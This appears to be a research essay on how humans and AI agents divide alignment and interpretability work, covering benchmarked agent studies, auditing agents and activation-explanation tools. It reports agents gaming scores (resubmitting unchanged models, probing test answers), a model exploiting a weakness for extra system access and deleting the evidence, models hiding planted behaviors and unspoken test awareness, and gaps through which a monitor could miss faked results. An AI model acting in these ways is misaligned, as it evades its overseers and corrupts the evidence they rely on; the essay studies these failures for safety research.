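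Alpöge could let Claude go further than he could check himself because a computer checked the result. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which software can verify every logical step. It is about 17 million lines long, which would take someone reading ten lines a minute about 14 working years. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how a second mathematician checked it within a day of its release. All 175,187 files compiled, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separately written checker also accepted it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

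People still had the important job of judging whether the five theorems in Lean really express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization, which was manageable with so few to check. Everything else could be correct without anyone understanding it, as much of it is for now. Rubinstein is writing a human-readable guide with three AI systems. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove outright.

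An alignment team can't divide its work this way for most of what it needs to know, because nobody can write down "this model is not scheming" as a theorem and have a computer check it. If an AI got as far ahead of the team as Claude got ahead of Alpöge, the team would have to trust the AI.

### Whether Claude needed the guidance

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. Marcus points to months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy as saying that Alpöge made the right choices at the right time.

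Alpöge's own account supports the claim that his guidance shaped this proof. But Claude might have found another route without him, and nobody has reported running the same model on the problem for the same time without a mathematician. Williams also notes that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October. It seems unlikely that each had months of guidance from someone like Alpöge.

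The closest thing to an unsteered attempt came in August, with an earlier model. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but it improved on a related result in the process. The software company MindStudio's blog reports that the employee, Jared Sumner, wasn't a mathematician and mostly sent messages of encouragement. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and a colleague then examined the work, while Claude and another employee wrote a version in Lean.

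A person with no relevant expertise got a new mathematical result by telling an AI to keep going, but an extra day didn't help the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied. Although these are only anecdotes, a plausible reason for the difference is that an AI that keeps trying can usually find out whether a mathematical argument works, while in open-ended research it can keep following a bad plan without ever finding out that the plan is bad.

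### Which human contributions mattered

The evidence is strongest for human contributions that catch a specific mistake. Catching any of these mistakes would have improved at least one of the papers: an experiment that can't answer its question, a test too weak to rule out an idea, or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Catching them also takes little time if the person looks at the right moment.

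Choosing the problem probably mattered too, especially in Alpöge's case, but a person chose the topic or question in all of these studies, so none of them tested this. The closest evidence is from Agent Laboratory, where researchers each steered one paper on a topic of their own and one on a set question. They scored the papers on their own topics slightly higher (4.25 compared with 4.0), while outside graders scored the papers on set questions higher (4.5 compared with 4.25). There were too few papers for either difference to mean much.

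In much of science, AI needs physical tests, whether people or machines carry them out. Google's AI co-scientist, for example, has agents debate hypotheses but, as Liu and colleagues note, doesn't run experiments, so someone else has to test its ideas. AutoResearchClaw scored 0.91 out of 1 on a set of biology tasks, which included predicting which genes to remove from *E. coli* bacteria to make them produce more of the chemical succinate, but it worked entirely in computer models of metabolism. The score shows that it carried out the analysis properly, but someone would have to grow the bacteria to learn whether the predictions were true. Liu and colleagues also report only steered runs on these tasks, so their results don't show what the steering added.

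Success stories are also a biased sample. Many mathematicians have probably spent weeks guiding an AI on a famous problem without success, and few of them write about it. To learn how much Alpöge's choices mattered, we would have to know how often similar choices failed.

Even the controlled comparisons leave out the cost of the person's time. A run of AutoResearchClaw costs between $3 and $15. If an expert spent two hours steering a project at $100 an hour, that $200 would buy at least 13 more unsteered runs. Based on the best-of-three experiment, two extra runs might provide about half of CoPilot's gain in average quality. But someone would have to pick the best paper, and an AI reviewer that rates weak papers above the conference average might pick the wrong one.

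## What happened when AI agents did alignment research

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including the one in the deception project described earlier. They also compared agents that started from a researcher's idea with agents that chose their own, in the largest test so far of whether a human starting point helps AI agents.

### Ten problems with a score

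Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first surveyed the literature for them. Each of the five posted its results to a shared forum and leaderboard, where the others could extend its code.

The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method covered:

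gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, closes 80% of the gap. They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on a single test.

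The system froze each agent's write-up before training, so the agent couldn't change its reasoning to fit the result. Monitors blocked methods that used benchmark data, copied answers from a stronger model or didn't match the write-up. A hidden benchmark for each failure tested the same kind of misbehavior in a new setting.

The table gives the best method's score, along with how long the agents took to pass the best idea from a human researcher.

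| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | Almost none |
| Deception | States what it knows is false | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Treats demographic groups differently | 60% | 6.7 |
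| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to decide which methods to test further, so an automated audit called Petri is a fairer test. The chosen methods also beat the original model in almost every comparison in that audit.

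A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the model that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, so it could have missed tricks that the agents didn't recognize as cheating either.

The check on general ability could miss real losses. It rejected a method only if the model did clearly worse at general knowledge, grade-school mathematics or following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but every method passed because each drop was within the margin of error. If the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, since they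 share test questions and some of the models, but the pattern still suggests a real loss of ability. The first version of the paper described the methods as "preserving" general ability, which the revised version changed to "largely preserving". The revision also removed "Reliably" from the title.

### Agents against 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average (95% interval: 1.9 to 10.9 hours).

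The average includes three failures on which the human ideas were easy to beat. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero, so the agents only had to score above zero. On power seeking, the single human idea failed the check on general ability. On the other four failures, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas.

The best human proposal was also much better than the average one. Anthropic reports that on deception, human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents averaged 85% over several runs. But the agents' best method in the main run did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed about 68% of the gap.

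The comparison was unfair to the researchers because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. An idea that worked on two benchmarks and narrowly failed on a third got zero, even if its author could have fixed the problem in an hour.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high by chance. That would explain more than half of the agents' lead over the best human idea on sycophancy (26% to 12%), but very little of their lead on jailbreaks (67% to 10%).

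### Starting from a human idea

Another test avoids both problems and is more relevant to mixed teams. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from one of the 30 human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. They told the agents in the first group to implement the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. Both groups could revise their methods as often as they liked within the same limits.

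The two groups did about equally well. On these problems, a specific idea from an experienced researcher added little or nothing to what the agents could find themselves. There is little evidence on any single failure (power seeking, for example, had only one run of each kind), but the pooled results show no sign of a benefit.

One likely reason is that the agents would often have found similar ideas anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. They differed mainly in detail. The researcher's version focused on questions where the model had given in, while the agent's paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts.

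Both groups of agents also read the same survey of published research, most of it written by people. The test therefore shows that one more human idea didn't help, but not how well agents would do without any human ideas.

Giving a team several human ideas didn't help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams with no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each of the five agents, running each setup seven times. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts as the agents settled on the same family of methods. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

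### The earlier study of weak teachers

Different starting points did help in the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise an AI more capable than they are. The study used this measure:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

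The ceiling is how well the student does when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The agents recovered 97% of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The two human researchers recovered 23% by tuning four published methods.

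Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents got no suggestions. They soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic says they still recovered almost three times as much as the human researchers did. In development runs, agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

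One plausible explanation for the two studies' different results is that the April suggestions helped by steering the agents in different directions. The suggestions contained little expertise, and a person could write nine of them in a few minutes. But the studies used different models and problems, and Wen and colleagues ran only one team in each condition, so the difference could have other causes.

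The April methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The method that brought no clear improvement in Anthropic's production training used the student model's own preferences to correct the teacher's mistakes, but those preferences were too weak on the production data to help.

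Some of the agents' other solutions avoided the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. Other agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified these entries but had not predicted the tricks.

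### What people still decided

In the August study, people chose the failures and benchmarks and set the rules. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the answers were right and the test measured the intended behavior.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of one of these decisions by giving a team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The team closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks it hadn't seen, its method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. The researchers repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, and again almost none of the gain carried over. How people set up the score therefore affected whether the agents' fix worked beyond the benchmark they were given.

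Agents may be able to take over this work too, but they weren't good at it in October. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for AI research systems and revise them over ten rounds. A benchmark counted as better if the systems scored lower on it, as long as AI judges considered it valid.

Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark too easy to reveal much, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. For a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, the model scored 83.1 when the agent had one sentence of human direction. The score fell to 65.9 when the agent had a detailed specification and a set of sources. On a second topic, the scores were 90.7 with one sentence and 84.4 with detailed direction.

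The unaided score comes from one run on a topic the agent chose, and the same model built the tests and served as judge. Still, detailed human direction seems to have helped the agent design a test much more than it helped Chen and colleagues' agents do well on one.

Chen and colleagues propose a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, while a researcher who spent all eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

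The $4 covers only the use of the AI model. At the April study's $22 an hour, which included computing for experiments, the agents would cost about $700. They would still be cheaper, but by a factor of less than two instead of more than nine. Neither figure includes the time people spent building the benchmarks. No group in the study tested the last step of the proposal, in which people refine the agents' methods.

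### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

One of the August experiments resembled a step of the bootstrapping loop. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

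This is impressive evidence for the weak claim that AI can speed up alignment research. It is weaker evidence for the strong claim. The agent worked directly toward the audit score, but a production model also has to behave well in ways the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. Nobody asked Sonnet 5 to judge whether the new model was safe to deploy, which is the decision the loop depends on.

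### How the four views read the results

People who think mixed teams are enough can point to the effect of good benchmarks. Agents searched far more methods than people could have, and human decisions about how to score those methods made the search worthwhile. But people contributed in fewer ways than many supporters expect, since researchers' ideas for solving the problem didn't improve the results.

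The weakest-link view fits Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the main bottleneck is moving to the design of tests. Some evidence also suggests that extra searching added little safety. On the Petri scale, where 10 is worst, the original model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, with scores of 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1 in the same order. But Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these failures, and such small models may have had little room left to improve.

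People who distrust human judgment can accept almost all of these results, because the study deliberately avoided tasks that are hard to supervise. A benchmark can also contain the kind of unnoticed error that worries Bowkis and colleagues. If the people who chose the tests all overlooked the same kind of deception, the agents would have had no reason to fix it.

The results give the most support to the view that the mixed stage will be short. After the April study, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI (2026) that people would lose their only meaningful role in this research once AI could propose its own directions effectively. By August, agents could propose directions as well on their own as with a researcher's help, at least when a "direction" meant a method for solving a problem that someone else had defined.

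To distinguish between these views, researchers need a problem that doesn't come with a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues created such problems from the questions of unpublished papers, and a developer could do the same with an alignment failure it had investigated but not made public. Each team would get only the first few transcripts of the failure. It would have to work out what was going wrong, design its own tests, fix the model and estimate how likely the fix was to hold up. The developer could then test the fixed model using the tests it had built during its own longer investigation.

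The experiment would compare researchers alone, agents alone, agents given a researcher's idea, and agents working with researchers who supply the idea, choose the tests, and interpret the results. Repeating it with a newer model would show whether the human contribution was shrinking.

| View | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mixed teams are enough | Agents with researchers throughout do much better than either alone, in far less time than researchers need |
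| The slowest skill sets the pace | They do better, but take nearly as long as researchers alone |
| Human judgment is too unreliable | Even the teams with researchers are confident in fixes that then fail |
| The mixed stage will be short | Agents alone come close to the mixed team, and the newer model closes most of the remaining difference |

The group that starts from a human idea would show whether the August result holds when nobody supplies a score. If that group did no better than agents alone, but researchers who stayed involved made a large difference, the valuable human contribution would be judging the work as it develops. The developer's own investigation might also have missed something, so the experimenters should deliberately train some of the failures into a model so that their cause is known.

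## Interpretability research divided between humans and AI

In the August study, the agents could use benchmarks to check whether their methods worked. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network, rarely have such a test because usually nobody knows the right answer. If they hand this work to AI, they have to find a way to judge the AI's explanations.

Researchers need help from AI because the task is so large. As a language model reads, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, for each word. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the activations down into *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to French text and another to insults. There can be millions of features, and at ten minutes each, one person would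 need about 83 working years to examine a million.

### How AI explains a feature

OpenAI introduced the standard method in 2023, in a study that Leike co-wrote. The study used GPT-4 to try to explain individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. In this method, one AI reads passages in which a neuron is very active and writes an explanation, such as "words about the sea". A second AI uses the explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of some passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

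*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses this score for features, with predictions on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers have been able to apply the method to millions of features because nobody has to read the explanations.

An explanation can score highly and still contain a serious mistake. Suppose a feature is active whenever a sentence contains a lie, except when the lie is about test results, in which case a different feature is active instead. The AI explains the feature as "lies", and the scorer tests this explanation on 100 sentences.

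| Kind of sentence | Number | Predicted activity | Real activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about anything except test results | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Lies about test results | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| No lie | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97, and an explanation that mentioned the exception would score 1, so the two explanations look almost equally good. But a monitor that watched this feature would miss every faked test result, which may be the kind of lie a safety team cares about most. If the 100 sentences happened to include no lie about test results, the wrong explanation would get a perfect score.

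Real features can have gaps like this. *DECODE* (2026) describes *feature absorption*, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature is active instead. Scoring features one at a time doesn't reveal this, because each one looks fine by itself. Someone has to think of trying lies about test results, which is much easier for a person who knows what the explanation is for.

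The score also measures only what a feature goes along with. Switching off the "lies" feature might not make the model any more honest.

### Scores that ignore the explanation

The passages in a test can give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. In these tests, an AI sees a short passage with some words marked and decides whether they fit the explanation. The website had cut the passages around the point where the feature was most active, so 91% of them had that point exactly in the middle.

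Chen tried a rule that answers yes whenever the middle word is marked and never looks at the explanation. Across 500 features, it was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the AI scorers. (These figures give equal weight to passages with and without the feature, so guessing would score 50%.)

The website hadn't recorded which words were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. If the marks in the passages without the feature were random, the rule's accuracy falls to 88.0%, and it no longer clearly beats the AI scorers. But a rule that only counts the marks avoids most of this uncertainty, and it scored 96.9%.

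OpenAI's 2023 data had a similar flaw because it listed the passages with the strongest activity first. Predicting activity in the first five passages gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, which used the explanations.

The explanations may still have been useful. The few cases that could have revealed whether the AI scorers were using the shortcut showed no sign that they were. Chen also cut new passages at random points, so that the position no longer provided a clue. A commercial model then scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled among the features. Chen recommends always reporting the best score that a rule can get without using the explanation.

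Even without such shortcuts, scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that choices about how to run the test accounted for most of the variation in scores.

These examples show how much a person can contribute at the right point. Nobody could have checked millions of explanations one by one, but noticing one flaw in the test changes how we should interpret all of them. Such a flaw can still go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's data had been public for three years before Chen described the shortcut in it.

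### Agents that test their own explanations

In the original method, the AI only reads the examples it is given. MAIA, an agent from 2024, could also design experiments and use the results to revise its ideas. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to tell them apart. Its explanations were better than those an AI wrote in one attempt. An agent like this might find the exception in the "lies" example by writing sentences about faked test results.

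Other agents try to explain *circuits*, which are groups of components that perform a task together. One such task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already studied. The agent looked at which words each component attended to, replaced the component's output to see what changed, and then described the component's role.

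The agent's descriptions matched the published ones fairly well, but so did descriptions from an AI that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Haklay and colleagues found two reasons to distrust the comparison with published descriptions.

Claude already knew some of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the components of the Mary-and-John circuit and their published roles, although during the study it never mentioned recognizing the task. Its accuracy fell when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it wasn't relying only on memory.

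The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that correctly rejected the published description would have lost marks.

They therefore tried a test that needs no human answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their internal weights should hardly change what the model does. By this measure, the experts' groupings were better than the agent's on average in all five tasks, though the difference was tiny in two. The best of the agent's fifteen groupings beat the experts' on three tasks. This suits Leike's idea of letting AI make many attempts and filtering the results, since the swap test can filter them without human judgment.

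In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small circuits to avoid memorized answers. The circuits were built from short computer programs, so the role of every component was known. The agent had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component did, and work out the whole circuit's task.

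| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Quality of descriptions, out of 1 | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the most common role would be right 44% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also identified each circuit's task more reliably than it described the circuit's parts. It could see examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs, which may have been enough to recognize what the circuit did without understanding how.

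The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses. They failed more often when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code didn't run or they never settled the question. Better coding should fix some of these failures, but deciding what would count as a sufficient test takes research judgment. The agents' task was also easier than a human researcher's would be, because they didn't have to find the circuits themselves.

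### Turning activations into text

Another approach skips features and circuits and translates activations directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The training gives higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions.

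Anthropic used these autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. During an investigation of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model exploited a weakness to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the descriptions of the model's activations presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

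Findings like these would be very useful if the descriptions were reliable, but training rewards descriptions for how well the activations can be reconstructed from them, not for whether they are true. A description could get a high reward by repeating the passage the model had just read, without showing how the model interpreted it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good. Much simpler classifiers sorted the same activations better.

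More training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they tested improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some then got worse even as reconstruction kept improving. One of these was the ability to reveal how a model had solved a math problem without writing out its steps. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, likewise found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior but also included more details unsupported by the text. A different training method kept the benefit and slowed the increase in invented details.

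Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in descriptions by having an AI judge reward true statements and penalize false ones. When they did this for too long, the descriptions became vague. The judge could also check only claims about the text, so it couldn't check whether a model was trying to avoid detection, which is the kind of claim an auditor most needs to check.

*Activation oracles*, a related tool with similar faults, answer questions about activations, such as "Is the model hiding something?" *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and vagueness among their main problems. Their answers also come without any indication of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) describes a test in which an oracle had to find a secret word. Having it score a list of possible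 words produced more accurate answers and better estimates of confidence, but this method works only if the auditor already has some idea of what the answer might be.

### Searching for hidden flaws

*Auditing agents* use such tools to look for misbehavior in a model. Researchers test these agents by training a flaw into a model and checking whether the agents find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and was further trained not to confess to it.

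An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of a standard Petri audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Many AI-written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
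| Many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Many AI-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools get the model to produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, where it tends to reveal more. None of them examines the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations helped on the easiest models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models better trained not to confess, tools that had helped before often made the agent perform worse.

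Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. It ran the tools too rarely, couldn't tell important results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A person might have done better at all three, but the study didn't test people working with the agent. Haiku 4.5 is also a small and fairly old model, so a current one would probably use more of the evidence.

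Allowing ten guesses makes the agent look more useful than it would be in practice, because someone would still have to find out which guess was right. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier test in which single agents found a model's hidden objective only 13% of the time, partly because they fixated on their first ideas. Running many agents and having another AI combine their findings raised the rate to 42%. If attempts were independent and someone could always recognize the right answer, ten attempts would find the objective 75% of the time. Attempts by the same model are not fully independent, but recognizing a good lead probably helps a lot.

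Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its intentions would be a harder test and more relevant to the bootstrapping loop.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A tool that finds planted flaws may be much less helpful with behavior that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, claiming that the results ran from 2 to 9 when they ran from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed them "a" and "b".

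Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three tools: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behavior. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than they were from the conversation alone. This was true of agents from three companies, and it was still true after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

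Several of the researchers had helped develop the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The tools changed the agent's predictions, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior, but they stated that the detail caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

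The test has its own limits, since researchers can make an edit and see its effect without a tool to predict it. The tools might be more valuable for noticing something nobody had thought to ask about, as in the audits of Claude. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that success with planted flaws will carry over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes making these tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

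### Anthropic's change of priorities

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI systems work inside before they became overwhelmingly powerful. The company's interpretability team had long pursued this by trying to break models into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behavior.

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses mainly on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already described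 a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Lindsey gives two reasons why the work is more urgent. First, newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Second, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" when they did.

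The change also affects how people and AI can divide the work. Explaining every feature in a model is a huge but repetitive job, and nobody has to decide in advance which features matter. An investigation starts with a particular incident and a question about it, such as whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. People can leave much of the search to AI, but they have to decide what to find out.

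### The work that remains for people

People still choose what to explain, partly because natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on every word of a long conversation. Averaging the activations over a longer passage takes less compute, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the best length depends on the target. A secret word was easiest to detect from a single position, while invented facts were easier to detect over a longer passage, so choosing the best length requires knowing what to look for.

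Choosing may take more time as the tools get cheaper, because people can ask more questions. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, hopes to pass part of this work to AI too. A person would ask, for example, "Does the model have an objective it wouldn't admit to?", and a specially trained AI would turn the question into a precise test and produce the evidence. People would then have to judge whether the test captured the question, much as they now judge definitions of deceptive alignment.

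People should need less time to check whether an explanation is true when an experiment can settle it. One of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations costs $1 to $2, and its result doesn't depend on whether the agent's explanation sounds convincing. The swap test for circuits has the same advantage. But people still have to look for flaws in the tests, and each new explanation method seems to need a different test.

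The hardest human work to reduce is deciding what a finding means for safety. Suppose an AI examines a million features and flags 0.1% of them as possible signs of deception. If a researcher needs an hour to judge each one, the thousand flagged features will take 25 working weeks. An AI could sort them first, but it might discard a feature that matters. Total human work could therefore grow even as people do a shrinking share of the research, unless the AI gets much better at recognizing what matters.

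The decision is even harder in the bootstrapping loop, because the team must also interpret the absence of a finding. If an agent searches a new model and reports nothing suspicious, the model may be safe or the agent may have missed the problem. The success rates on planted flaws can help the team estimate how likely a miss is, but only if real flaws are about as easy to find. A natural language autoencoder adds another complication, because the part that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under investigation. If that model had already learned to hide something, the team would need evidence that the copy no longer hid it.

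## Whether checking the output becomes the bottleneck

AI agents can produce findings faster than people can judge them, in interpretability and most other kinds of alignment research. The amount of harm depends on how many flawed results people miss.

Suppose a team's agents produce 150 results in a week, about as many as the agents in the August study produced for each alignment failure. Fifteen of them have a flaw the score doesn't reveal, such as a method that only teaches the model to recognize the test. The team has time to read 20. If it picks them at random and spots every flaw it reads, it will find two on average and miss 13. The team has about a 10% chance of finding none.

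| What changes | Flawed results found | Flawed results missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 13 |
| An automatic filter flags 12 of the flawed results and 18 of the sound ones, and the team reads 20 of those 30 | 8 | 7 |
| The same filter, but the team also throws away the 10 flagged results it didn't read | 8 | 3 |
| Each check takes half the time and still catches every flaw | 4 | 11 |
| Each check takes half the time and catches 70% of flaws | 2.8 | 12.2 |
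| The agents produce only 40 results, of which 2 are flawed | 1 | 1 |

The filter helps most when the team is willing to discard results, although here that means losing six sound ones. But the team can't find the three flaws that the filter misses by reading flagged results, however many it reads. When the team has fewer and better results, it finds the fewest flaws and also misses the fewest, so the number of flaws a team finds is a poor measure of how safe its remaining results are.

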